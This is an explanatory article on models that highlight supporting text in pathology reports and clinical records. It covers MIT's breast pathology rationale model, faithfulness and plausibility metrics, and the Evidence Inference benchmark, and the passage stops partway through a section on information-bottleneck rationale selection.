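# Showing doctors the evidence: models that highlight text in pathology reports and clinical records

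## What it means to check a finding against the record

Evidence highlighting means building a model that presents each finding from a medical text with the passage behind it. Hospitals record much of what they know about a patient in ordinary sentences, and researchers train models to turn those sentences into something a computer can count, such as a diagnosis, a billing code or a level of risk. A doctor has little to check if the model gives only its answer. In *Making computers explain themselves*, a 2016 MIT News article, Tao Lei, then a graduate student at MIT, named the lack of evidence as one major reason doctors distrust machine learning.

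Here is an invented report on a breast biopsy:

> Left breast, core biopsy.
>
> Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2.
>
> Tumour cells within a small space lined by endothelium, at the edge of the invasive focus.
>
> Ductal carcinoma in situ, solid type, also present.
>
> Oestrogen receptor positive, HER2 negative.

A model reads these lines and returns "lymphovascular invasion: present". The term means that cancer cells have entered the small lymphatic channels or blood vessels near the tumour. MyPathologyReport's patient guide *Invasive Breast Carcinoma* explains that these vessels can carry the cells to lymph nodes or distant parts of the body. A wrong label matters because the *Atlas of breast cancer early detection*, from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, links the finding to a higher risk of local recurrence and to reduced survival.

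If the model gives only the label, the doctor can either believe it or read the report from the top. Searching for "lymphovascular invasion" will not help her, because the report never uses those words. If the model also highlights "Tumour cells within a small space lined by endothelium", she can go straight to that line and see that the pathologist described the finding in other words. She can also check that the space is described as lined by endothelium (the cells that line a vessel), because the IARC atlas requires a clear rim of it before a space counts as lymphovascular.

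A highlight can also expose a mistake. MyPathologyReport's *Lymphovascular Invasion (LVI)* lists "present", "not identified" and "suspicious" among the usual wordings. If the model returned "present" but highlighted "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion", a doctor who compared the two could see that the model had overstated the finding. Showing the evidence does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Only experiments can settle whether doctors catch more errors with highlights.

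### The texts, the tasks and MIMIC

A pathology report is a specialist's account of a piece of tissue, and it is usually short. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a discharge summary as a long narrative of why the patient came to hospital, what happened during the stay and what should follow. Clinicians write progress notes during the stay. All three kinds of document are untidily written. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*, for example, describes discharge summaries full of typos, specialised abbreviations and numbers, with similar information worded in many ways.

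Researchers want to do three things with pathology reports and clinical records. The first is to fill a database with a row for each patient and a column for each finding, such as lymphovascular invasion. The second is to assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which a hospital attaches to a stay for billing and statistics. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which "severe hypertension" supports the code I10 and a history of smoking supports F17; the codes and the main diagnosis together determine what the hospital gets paid. The third is to predict risk, as in *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, where the outcome is death in intensive care. A sentence somewhere in the record usually settles a database entry or a code, but no sentence can settle whether a patient will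 die in intensive care, so a highlighted snippet can at best point to a reason for worry.

Most published studies take their records from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, with progress notes, discharge summaries and ICD-9 codes. The article also gives 53,423 as the number of admissions, but its table shows that this is the number of intensive-care stays. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor database, which covers 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022, of whom 141,175 came only to the emergency department.

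The free text for MIMIC-IV is in a separate dataset, MIMIC-IV-Note, which has 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. MIT's documentation lists no other kinds of note for it, so researchers who want progress notes have to go back to MIMIC-III, and those who study pathology reports have to find them elsewhere. Access is free, but researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Much of what the field knows about highlighting clinical text depends on how the staff of a single hospital write.

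### Three questions about one snippet

A snippet is any piece of the source text that a system highlights or quotes for the reader. It may bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the finding is true of this patient, whether the model relied on this passage, and whether the pattern the model learned across thousands of records is sound.

A doctor can use her medical training to judge whether the highlighted passage supports the label, without knowing anything about the model. But this only checks the label against the record, which can be an incomplete account of the patient's disease. A pathologist examines only the slides prepared from the tumour, so "not identified" lowers the concern about invasion without ruling it out, according to MyPathologyReport. A highlighted "not identified" therefore fully supports a database entry of "absent", but is weaker evidence that no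 tumour cell has entered a vessel.

Whether a model relied on the text it highlights is a fact about the model. Suppose the model actually responded to "grade 2", and a separate program then searched the report for the phrase that best fits the label. The doctor would see exactly the same highlight. The label would be right and the highlighted text would support it, but she would have learned nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge reliance by eye, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

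A pathologist might end his report with "see comment" whenever he finds vessel invasion. A model trained on his reports may learn to rely on that phrase, do well on them and fail at the next hospital. A highlight on "see comment" should make a doctor suspicious, but a doctor can't tell from one highlight in one patient's record whether the model has learned a sound pattern. To find out, someone has to collect highlights from many records and test the model on text from other hospitals.

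### Kinds of explanation, and two ways of being good

A rationale is the snippet or snippets that a model outputs as the reason for one prediction. An evidence span is a passage that a human expert has marked as supporting a label. Studies often compare the two.

An extractive explanation consists only of words copied from the source, while an abstractive explanation is in the model's own words, for example "the pathologist saw tumour cells inside a vessel, which amounts to lymphovascular invasion". An abstractive explanation is easier to read and can supply the step from "space lined by endothelium" to "vessel". But it can also contain things that are nowhere in the report, whereas a program can confirm a copied phrase by searching for it. Language models sometimes blur this distinction by changing text they are asked to copy. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*,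 Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked such models to copy out supporting passages, found that the copies did not always match the original, and had to write a procedure to align them with the text again.

Explanations also differ in whether they come before or after the prediction. In a select-then-predict model, one part picks a snippet and a second part predicts from that snippet alone. MIT's breast pathology work used this design. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the prediction, for a model that read the whole text. It usually scores every word for importance and highlights the words with the highest scores. These scores are often attention weights, which are numbers computed inside the model that set how much each position in the text contributes to a weighted average used for prediction.

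*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, treats select-then-predict models as faithful by construction, because we know which words the predicting part used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their caution seems right for half of the model, because we know what the predicting part read but not why the selecting part, which had the whole report, chose those words.

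This disagreement comes from a distinction central to the field, between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it matches what a human expert would accept as a reason, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually drove the model's prediction.

Researchers usually measure plausibility by overlap with evidence spans, usually scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the selected text that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct text that was selected). If the expert marks the nine words "Tumour cells within a small space lined by endothelium" and the model highlights only the first six, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. The F1 is fairly high even though the model missed "lined by endothelium", the words that identify the space as a vessel.

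Faithfulness has no such answer key, and measuring how useful highlights are to people is a poor substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misstate what the model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a convincing but unfaithful explanation shown to someone, such as a judge, who takes it for the model's reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

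This is too severe for a doctor with the chart open. If she wants to know whether her patient has vessel invasion, a passage that states it is good evidence whether or not the model used it. It is dangerous, though, to take the same passage as a reason to trust the model on the next patient. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because some gap between an explanation and the model is unavoidable, and that advice is easier to accept.

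### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in numbers

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness by running the model again on altered text. Sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when the model sees only the snippet. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction weakens when the snippet is gone from the text. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its label on the full text x, and r is the snippet, then

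sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

The middle column below applies the formulas to the biopsy report, using invented probabilities for "present". The last column is for a longer report that states the fact three times (in the diagnosis, the microscopic description and a closing summary), but the model highlights only one of them.

| | Fact stated once | Fact stated three times |
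|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Snippet alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Report without the snippet | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency (loss with the snippet alone) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness (loss without the snippet) | 0.60 | 0.02 |

When the text states the fact once, both results fit the claim that the model relied on the highlighted phrase. The model keeps nearly all of its confidence when given only that phrase, and loses most of it when the phrase is removed. When the text states the fact three times, comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in confidence after the phrase is removed, falls to 0.02 because the model can still use the other two mentions. The snippet still gives a doctor all she needs. Testing whether the model relies on the fact would require deleting all three mentions together.

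*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example of this, a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the human annotator had marked one. The marked insult was fully sufficient, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001. The same thing can easily happen with clinical records because they contain so much repetition. Li and colleagues count drugs that point to a diagnosis and repeated mentions of a finding as valid evidence that sparse marking leaves out. Beckh and colleagues describe some coders who marked only enough to justify a code and others who marked everything. A low comprehensiveness score on a discharge summary is therefore a weak reason to reject a snippet.

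Sufficiency can mislead as well. Carton and colleagues give the example of "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down", where the annotator reasonably marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. The snippet got almost no credit because the model failed to recognise the contradiction from those two words.

A model's default answer distorts the score in the other direction. One of their models predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment, so an empty snippet counted as almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by comparing each snippet with a blank page. If the biopsy model gives "present" a probability of 0.20 on a blank page and 0.90 on the full report, the snippet's 0.85 covers 0.65 of the 0.70 difference, or 93%. If the blank page already gets 0.80, the same 0.85 covers half of the difference.

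Comparing papers also requires checking whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. DeYoung and colleagues report sufficiency as a loss, so the snippet scores 0.05 and lower is better. Carton and colleagues subtract the loss from one, so the same snippet scores 0.95 and a score of 0.05 would be poor. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also reverses the scale and corrects for the blank page. For comprehensiveness, higher is better in all of them. Li and colleagues report a loss in coding performance, such as the share of correct codes among the model's eight top-ranked ones, which can't be compared directly with a drop in one probability.

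## MIT's breast pathology reports: a model that must predict from the words it selects

MIT's breast pathology project began as an attempt to fill a database, and the classifiers that filled it gave labels without reasons. The MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay explains the medical aim in *Moving Beyond Supervised Realm*, the slides of a 2017 talk. Some biopsies show atypical lesions, which are not cancer but may lead to it, and doctors hoped to lower that risk with preventive drugs. To learn how such lesions progress, they had to follow patients over time, and because some types are rare, they needed a very large collection of reports. The usual way to build such a collection is to pay people to read reports and type the findings into a table. The slides describe the resulting databases as laborious to make and full of errors and unknown values. A later review, *Performance of large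 language models for extracting clinical data*, finds that many institutions still do this work mainly by hand.

A keyword search does not solve the problem. The slides include a list by Kevin Hughes, of the surgical oncology division at Massachusetts General Hospital, headed "22 ways to say LCIS". LCIS is lobular carcinoma in situ, a growth of abnormal cells that stays inside the lobules of the breast. The list contains a misspelling ("Cardinoma"), several word orders and the phrase "In-Situ Carcinoma May Be Ductal Or Lobular". The pathologist who wrote that last phrase was unsure whether the growth was LCIS, and a "yes" in a database column would hide that doubt.

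In *Using machine learning to parse breast pathology reports*, published online in November 2016, Yala, Barzilay and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of manually labelled reports, one of 6,295 and one of 10,841. They then ran the classifiers on 91,505 reports that three Boston-area hospitals produced between 1978 and 2016. The system fills in 20 categories, including types of atypia and tumour receptors. According to Barzilay's slides, each category had its own classifier, which used short runs of words, and the system took two weeks to develop. Doctors can search the database for patients with a given set of findings and export the list.

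On 500 reports kept out of training, the average accuracy for a single category was 97%, and the system got every carcinoma and atypia category right for 90% of patients. (Barzilay's slides put the accuracy at 98.6%.) These are good results, but if the test reports are typical, an average column of the database has about 2,700 wrong entries out of 91,505, and a researcher who exports a list of patients can't tell which entries are wrong without opening the reports. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare findings. If only 3% of reports mention a finding, a program that always answers "absent" is 97% accurate but never detects it.

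The researchers argued for showing reasons on the grounds of trust. Barzilay told MIT News that a prediction needs a justification wherever a wrong one would have serious consequences. Lei repeated his point about doctors' distrust in *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP* (2017), the slides of his thesis defence. The researchers offered no survey of doctors to support this judgement. The 2,700 errors seem to me a better argument than trust, because a highlighted phrase beside each entry would let a researcher check a list of patients without rereading every report.

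Knight (2017) described the project for general readers in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, an MIT Technology Review article. He wrote that Barzilay started working with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital after finishing her own cancer treatment. Boing Boing's *AI has a legibility problem* reprints the passage, in which he writes that she, her colleague Tommi Jaakkola and a student added a step that highlights snippets "representative of a pattern it has discovered". That wording is too strong, since a single highlight reveals little about the model's general pattern.

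### A generator and an encoder

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, describe the method behind the highlights, which uses two neural networks, a generator and an encoder. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. The program then randomly keeps or deletes each word according to its probability, and the encoder predicts the label from only the words that remain.

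Lei and colleagues built two versions of the generator. Both use the context on either side of a word, so "present" can get a high probability of selection after "vessel invasion" and a low one after "biopsy site". The simpler version draws each choice independently of the others. The other works from left to right and takes its earlier choices into account, which makes it easier to select a whole phrase.

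For the encoder, the researchers used a type of network that Lei had designed for patterns with gaps in them. His doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Lei, 2017), gives the example of "not good", "not so good" and "not nearly as good", which express similar opinions with the key words at different distances from each other. The two networks can use other designs, and the researchers later used a different kind for the pathology reports.

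### What a selected word costs

If the aim were only to predict well, the generator would do best to select everything. Lei and colleagues therefore charge it for the words it selects. For a text x, a label y and a selection z, in which each word has the value 1 if the generator selected it and 0 if not, the cost is

cost = (enc(z, x) − y)² + λ1 · (words selected) + λ2 · (switches between selected and unselected)

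Here enc(z, x) is the encoder's prediction from the selected words, so the squared term penalizes wrong predictions. A switch is any place where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The researchers choose λ1 and λ2 before training. Raising λ1 makes snippets shorter, and raising λ2 makes them less scattered.

If λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 = 0.02, selecting four consecutive words in the middle of a text adds a penalty of 4 × 0.01 for the words and 2 × 0.02 for the switches at either end, or 0.08 in total. Four isolated words also add 0.04 for the words, but each has a switch on both sides, so the eight switches add 0.16 and the total is 0.20. The isolated words therefore have to improve the prediction much more to be worth selecting.

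The same settings lead the generator to fill small gaps between selected words. Leaving a three-word gap creates two switches, for a penalty of 0.04, whereas selecting the three words adds a penalty of 0.03. At four words the penalties are equal. This break-even length depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and Lei and colleagues used the same ratio, with λ2 twice λ1, in their main test. A highlighted phrase may therefore contain words that contribute nothing to the prediction and were selected because including them reduced the penalty.

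The invented 38-word biopsy report from the previous section shows how the parts of the loss function work against each other. The correct label, "present", counts as 1. The encoder's probabilities are again invented.

| Selected words | Encoder's probability of "present" | Squared error | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| "Oestrogen receptor positive" | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
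| "Tumour cells within a small space lined by endothelium" | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| The whole report | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The whole report gives the best prediction, but the penalty for the 29 additional words far outweighs the small gain in accuracy. Selecting only "Tumour cells" and "lined by endothelium" would leave a four-word gap, so the penalty would be 0.13, the same as for the full phrase.

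In their main test, on product reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ1 much lower, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, because the prediction errors were also much smaller. They chose this range to keep the snippets from being too long or too short. The length of a highlight therefore depends on the researchers' preference as well as the amount of evidence in the text. A hospital could choose a different λ1, for instance to show doctors more of the surrounding wording.

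### Training by trial and error

A 38-word report allows 2 to the power of 38 selections, or about 275 billion, and a pathology report of a thousand words allows more than any computer could go through. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections at random from the generator's current probabilities, let the encoder predict from each and calculate the costs. For the generator's internal settings, θ, they estimate the direction of change from the average of

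cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where p(z | x) is the probability that the generator gave to selection z. The derivative gives the direction in which to change θ to make that selection more likely. Training moves the opposite way, and the cost determines how hard it pushes. In the table, "Oestrogen receptor positive" gets a push with a weight of 0.71 and the phrase about tumour cells one with a weight of 0.15. Since the probabilities of all selections have to add up to one, pushing expensive selections down hardest leaves more probability for cheap ones. This is a form of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992 for learning from rewards.

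The encoder learns from the same draws. At first it gets more or less random fragments and predicts badly from all of them, so the generator gets little guidance on which words are useful. Lei and colleagues saw this in their learning curves, where the snippets were poor early in training and improved sharply after a few passes through the data. The version with linked choices generally learned faster, though both versions reached about the same level. The researchers suggest that known techniques for reducing the randomness of estimates based on these draws would make training more stable.

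Nobody has to mark evidence in the reports to train the model. The training loss depends on the text, the label and the words the generator selects. If those words lead to the right label with a low loss, the generator becomes more likely to select them again. A hospital that has labelled a few thousand reports for a database therefore already has the training data. Byron Wallace of Northeastern University, whose group presented a similar method at the same conference, told MIT News that he thought the MIT method was better. His model needed people to mark the sentence that justified each label.

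The drawback is that nothing in the training objective represents a doctor's opinion. Lei and colleagues state that they assume a short selection is interpretable. But the pathologist's habitual "see comment" from the previous section is also short, and selecting it would satisfy the training objective. Because the generator processes the whole report, its choice of words could also convey the answer to the encoder, even if the words themselves are poor evidence.

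The penalty on selected words also gives the generator no reason to collect all the evidence. If a report clearly states vessel invasion three times, selecting more than one of those statements adds to the penalty but hardly improves the encoder's prediction, so training favors selecting only one. In the previous section's terms, training rewards sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. A doctor therefore can't assume that an unhighlighted passage is irrelevant to the finding.

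### The test on beer reviews

To test whether the selected words were sensible, Lei and colleagues needed texts in which people had already marked the relevant passages. They used reviews from BeerAdvocate, where users describe beers and rate their appearance, smell, palate and taste from 0 to 5 stars, along with an overall rating. The dataset has about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words. For 994 reviews, annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it describes. The researchers used these labels only for testing.

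People who like the look of a beer tend to like the rest of it, and the average correlation between the ratings for two aspects was 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the rating for appearance fairly accurately from a sentence about smell, so training would do little to make it select the right sentence. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained on reviews in which the ratings disagreed. For each aspect, they fitted a simple formula that predicted its rating from the others, and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews on which the formula was least accurate. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even in these reviews.

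They compared the generator with two other ways of choosing words. The first took the words and word pairs with the highest weights in a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that gives each one a fixed weight. The second took the words with the largest attention weights in a neural network. All methods had to select about the same amount of text, 13% or 14% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The table gives the share of selected words that were in a sentence about the right aspect.

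| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, separate choices | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, linked choices | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

In a review of average length, the model selects about 20 words for appearance, or 14% of the text, and fewer than one of them would be off topic. For palate it selects about ten words, and two would be off topic. MIT News calls palate the more nebulous concept, which may explain why the model does worse on it.

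The generator's advantage over attention does not depend on the amount of text selected. In Lei's thesis, the attention model's precision for appearance is 89.1% when it selects only the 1% of words it weights most heavily, and falls to 71.6% at 17% of the text. The generator reaches 96.3% at 14%. (At 13%, the curve in the thesis gives 77.1% for attention and the table gives 80.6%, a difference too small to affect the comparison.) However, the attention model was not trained to predict from a few words. It predicts from a weighted average over the entire review, and it was not trained to make its largest weights serve as an explanation.

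The precision figures measure only whether the selected words lie in sentences on the right topic, not whether those words express the reviewer's opinion. In "poured a nice dark brown with a tan colored head", a model that selected only "poured a" would score perfect precision for appearance. The researchers report precision without recall, so the figures do not penalize omissions either. MIT News presented the results as agreement with the human annotators and described the system as finding the same basis for judgement as they did, which goes well beyond what the test can support.

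This distinction could matter a great deal in a pathology report. If the report reads "No lymphovascular invasion is identified" and the model selects "lymphovascular invasion", every selected word is in the right sentence, so precision is 100%, but the highlight suggests the opposite of what the pathologist wrote.

### What the selection did to accuracy

Lei and colleagues measured prediction error as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An encoder given the full reviews had an error of 0.0087, which corresponds to being off by a little under half a star. The support vector machine trained on the same 260,000 reviews had an error of 0.0154, or about 0.6 stars. Its error was 0.0100 when it was trained on all 1.58 million.

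They then trained the generator and encoder together with various settings of λ1 and λ2, and plotted the error against the share of text selected. On the beer reviews, the error came close to that of the full-text encoder even when the generator selected few words, and it stayed clearly below that of the support vector machine. This fits the way reviewers tend to state their opinion of a beer in a few adjectives.

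This curve comes from models that predicted the ratings for all aspects together, while the precision figures come from models trained on one aspect at a time, using the specially selected reviews. Lei and colleagues do not report the prediction error of the models that reached 96.3% and 95.1% precision, so their results make it likely, but do not show, that the same model can be both accurate and on topic.

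A second experiment suggests that selecting words can help when a text contains a lot of irrelevant detail. The researchers took questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and trained the model to find earlier questions that asked the same thing. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the true matches are nearer the top of the list. Searching with the full body of the question scored 53.0, and searching with a selection of 11.6% of the words scored 54.6. The gain is small, and another setting, which selected 19.7% of the words, scored 52.6, slightly below the full body. The title alone scored 60.0, higher than any of these. The generator often selected error messages, which rarely appear in titles but identify a problem well.

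### The pathology reports

Barzilay's slides and Lei's defence slides both describe the same test on pathology reports, from Massachusetts General Hospital among others. The reports were long, at more than a thousand words, but had a regular structure. For each category the researchers had several thousand reports, and the model had to decide whether the disease or feature was present. They used convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns of words, for both the generator and the encoder. The F-scores were:

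| Finding | F-score |
|---|---|
| Invasive ductal carcinoma | 98% |
| Lobular carcinoma in situ | 97% |
| Lymphovascular invasion | 84% |

These F1 scores combine the precision and recall of the label "present", whereas the previous section used F1 to measure the overlap between a snippet and an expert's marks. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 84% would mean that the model missed 16 of every 100 reports with vessel invasion, and that 16 of every 100 reports it labelled "present" had none.

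The slides don't explain why the model did so much worse on vessel invasion, but the excerpts printed beside the scores suggest a likely reason. Invasive ductal carcinoma appears in capitals in the main diagnosis, while vessel invasion appears further down, in a table of findings or a separate sentence. One excerpt also has separate entries for lymphatic vessels ("Present") and blood vessels ("Not identified"), which the model has to combine into a single answer.

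Another example on Barzilay's slides shows what a short highlight can leave out. It reads "Lymphatic vessel invasion: Not identified. Blood vessel invasion: Suspicious", and its label is negative for lymphovascular invasion. A generator trained on such labels scores best by selecting only the first statement, because the second would add to the penalty and probably lower the probability the encoder gives to the labeled answer. The doctor would then see a highlight that fully supports the label, and would have to read at least the surrounding lines to notice the words that might make her question it.

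Barzilay used that example to explain a different method, which she had developed with Jaakkola and Yuan Zhang for findings that nobody has labelled. The researchers supply the names of a finding, such as "LCIS" and "Lobular Carcinoma In-Situ", and a network learns from them to score each sentence for relevance. A classifier trained on labels for one finding can then predict another by giving more weight to the relevant sentences. Its accuracy averaged 94.1% over six pairs of findings, compared with 96.9% for a classifier trained on labels for the finding itself. The method directs a model to the right part of a report with little effort, but it relies on the names of findings, and the invented biopsy report describes vessel invasion without naming it.

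Three results from the beer experiment are missing for the pathology reports. The slides give no F-score for the same network reading the whole report, so they do not show how much accuracy the model lost by using only the selected words. Comparing the F-scores with the 97% from the database would not show this either, because the 97% is an average accuracy over 20 categories. The slides also do not give the share of the text that the model selected or the precision of the selected words.

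The researchers also don't mention any step to separate findings that tend to occur together, as they had done with the beer ratings. Pathologists look for vessel invasion around an invasive tumour, so words about the tumour carry some information about the vessels. A model might select "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 3" as its reason for "lymphovascular invasion: present" and be right fairly often. Its F-score for that label would look good even though the highlighted words were not evidence for it.

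Both sets of slides also motivate the method with a harder task than the one the researchers tested. They show a pathology report with the prediction "high risk", which Lei's version specifies as a high risk of recurring cancer. The researchers measured whether the model could tell that a report mentions a finding, and a single sentence in the report can be enough to show that.

In 2016, MIT News described the pathology work as unpublished, and it seems to have stayed that way. Lei's February 2017 thesis covers the beer reviews and the AskUbuntu questions but not the pathology reports. Yala, Barzilay and Hughes later worked with Tang, Ouyang and colleagues on *Machine learning to parse breast pathology reports in Chinese* (2018), but that paper's stated aim is again to build a database. Other researchers have taken up the idea of showing evidence from medical reports. Dai (2023) applied rationale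 extraction to reports on bowel scans in *Rationale Extraction and Crohn’s Disease Detection from Computed Tomography Enterography Reports*, and *Extracting Coexisting Background Breast-Lesion Features from Stage I–III Invasive Breast Cancer* simply prompts a language model, GPT-4-turbo, for a supporting quote.

The slides report no test in which doctors judged the snippets. Two doctors checked the results for 500 reports, but those results were labels from the earlier database classifiers, which didn't produce snippets. When the press covered the project, it was still unknown whether a pathologist would accept the highlighted words as reasons, or would catch more of the wrong labels with their help.

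## Evidence Inference: what accuracy costs when a model may read only a snippet

MIT's slides do not show how much accuracy the pathology model lost by predicting from a few selected words. Researchers can measure this kind of loss on Evidence Inference, a public dataset of clinical trial reports in which doctors marked the passages that answer each question. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues built the dataset (*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, 2019) to help organisations that summarise medical evidence keep up with more than 100 new trial reports a day.

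Each question names a treatment, a comparator (the drug or placebo the other patients received) and an outcome. The model gets the question and an article of about 4,200 words. It has to determine whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, and find the passage that supports the answer. In one article, infliximab made no significant difference to menstrual pain compared with placebo, but patients on it took significantly more painkillers. Two thirds of the articles have questions with different answers, so a model can't rely on the general tone of the text.

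Trial reports are tidier than hospital notes and describe groups of patients. But finding the evidence in them is much like searching a long chart, where one or two sentences out of hundreds answer the question.

### Sixteen doctors and their marks

Lehman and colleagues hired 16 doctors through the freelancing site Upwork. Ten of them wrote the questions. Each looked for a passage that reported a result, turned it into a question, and recorded the answer and the passage. Three others answered the questions from the article and marked their own evidence, and the last three checked everything. The checkers rejected 3.8% of the questions, 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the evidence passages. The finished dataset has 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles and cost about $1.84 per question.

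In a pilot, three of the doctors reached an agreement of only 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After personal feedback, they reached 0.84 on the same questions and 0.75 on new ones.

DeYoung and colleagues added the dataset to their ERASER benchmark almost unchanged, dropping only the questions whose evidence they could not locate in the article. They also worried that the doctors had marked enough evidence to support each answer but not necessarily all of it, so they hired four medical professionals to mark everything relevant in 125 articles. Each article took about half an hour and cost $13. The fully marked part of the validation set has about five passages per question, compared with 1.3 in the ordinary validation set. A model that highlights one of the other passages may therefore be right but still be scored as wrong against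 the ordinary marks.

### Full text, own snippet and marked evidence

Researchers have tested three kinds of model on this task. The first reads all the text it is given, the second predicts from a snippet it selects itself, and the third is given the doctors' evidence and only has to interpret it.

Two later studies worked with less than the full article. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) used only abstracts, which average 349 words. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) gave its model only the stretch of each article that shared the most distinctive words with the question.

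| Study | Text available | All of that text | Model's own snippet | Doctors' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Full article | 0.520 | 0.423 | 0.739 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Full article | 0.429 | 0.461 to 0.708 | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Abstract | 0.73 | 0.68 | – |
| Paranjape and colleagues | One stretch of the article | 0.521 | 0.463 | 0.717 |

The scores are F1 for the answers. The first three studies average F1 equally across the three possible answers, while Paranjape and colleagues weight each answer by how common it is. The texts and networks also differ, so only scores within a row can be safely compared, and some of those comparisons are unsafe too.

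In the first and last rows, a model's score falls by 0.06 to 0.10 when it has to rely on its own snippet, and rises by about 0.2 when it gets the doctors' evidence. These models therefore did badly because they chose the wrong text, not because the text was short. The last column is an upper bound that a hospital couldn't expect to reach, since a doctor has to answer the question before she can mark the evidence for it.

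The second row has the widest range. The 0.708 comes from a pipeline in which one network learns from the doctors' marks to pick sentences and another answers from those sentences. Both networks are versions of the language model BERT that had already been trained on a large amount of scientific text. The full-text model scored 0.429 with an older kind of network, because DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on articles this long. Part of the 0.28 difference therefore comes from the change of network rather than from the snippet.

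The pipeline's snippets overlapped only moderately with the doctors' marks, with an F1 of 0.468, but its answers were nearly as good as those of models given the marks themselves. This is probably because the articles repeat their results. If an article reports the same result in five places, the pipeline can pick a different place from the one the doctor marked and still answer correctly.

DeYoung and colleagues' version of MIT's generator and encoder scored 0.461, but the overlap between its snippets and the doctors' marks was 0.000, even when the researchers trained the generator on those marks. Lehman and colleagues had tried a network that was given only the question, without the article, and it scored 0.472, because some treatments tend to produce significant results and others don't. A score of 0.461 is therefore about what one would expect from a model that predicts the answer from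 the question and shows the doctor an irrelevant snippet, or none, so such scores can be misleading on their own.

The full-text model in the same row failed in the opposite way. Its attention weights ranked the doctors' evidence far above other words, scoring 0.506 compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. A doctor would have found these highlights convincing, but deleting the highest-ranked words left the model's confidence practically unchanged, so it would have given the same answers without them.

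### Two ways to set the length

Researchers using MIT's generator find a suitable snippet length by trying different penalties. Jain and colleagues found this search slow and its results erratic. Their alternative, FRESH, has three steps.

1. Train a network on the full text and let it score every word for importance, for instance by its attention weights.
2. Cut out the stretch of fixed length with the highest total score. (A variant takes the highest-scoring words wherever they are.)
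3. Train a new network that only ever sees these snippets.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful to the first network, because a second network gives the final answer and sees only the snippet. Jain and colleagues set the snippet's length by taking the average share of the text that people had marked and rounding it to the nearest ten percent. For Evidence Inference that is 10%, or about 35 words of an abstract.

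Paranjape and colleagues select whole sentences and start from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. The aim is a compressed version Z of a text X that retains little information about X in general but a lot about the label Y. In symbols, training should minimise

I(X, Z) − β · I(Z, Y)

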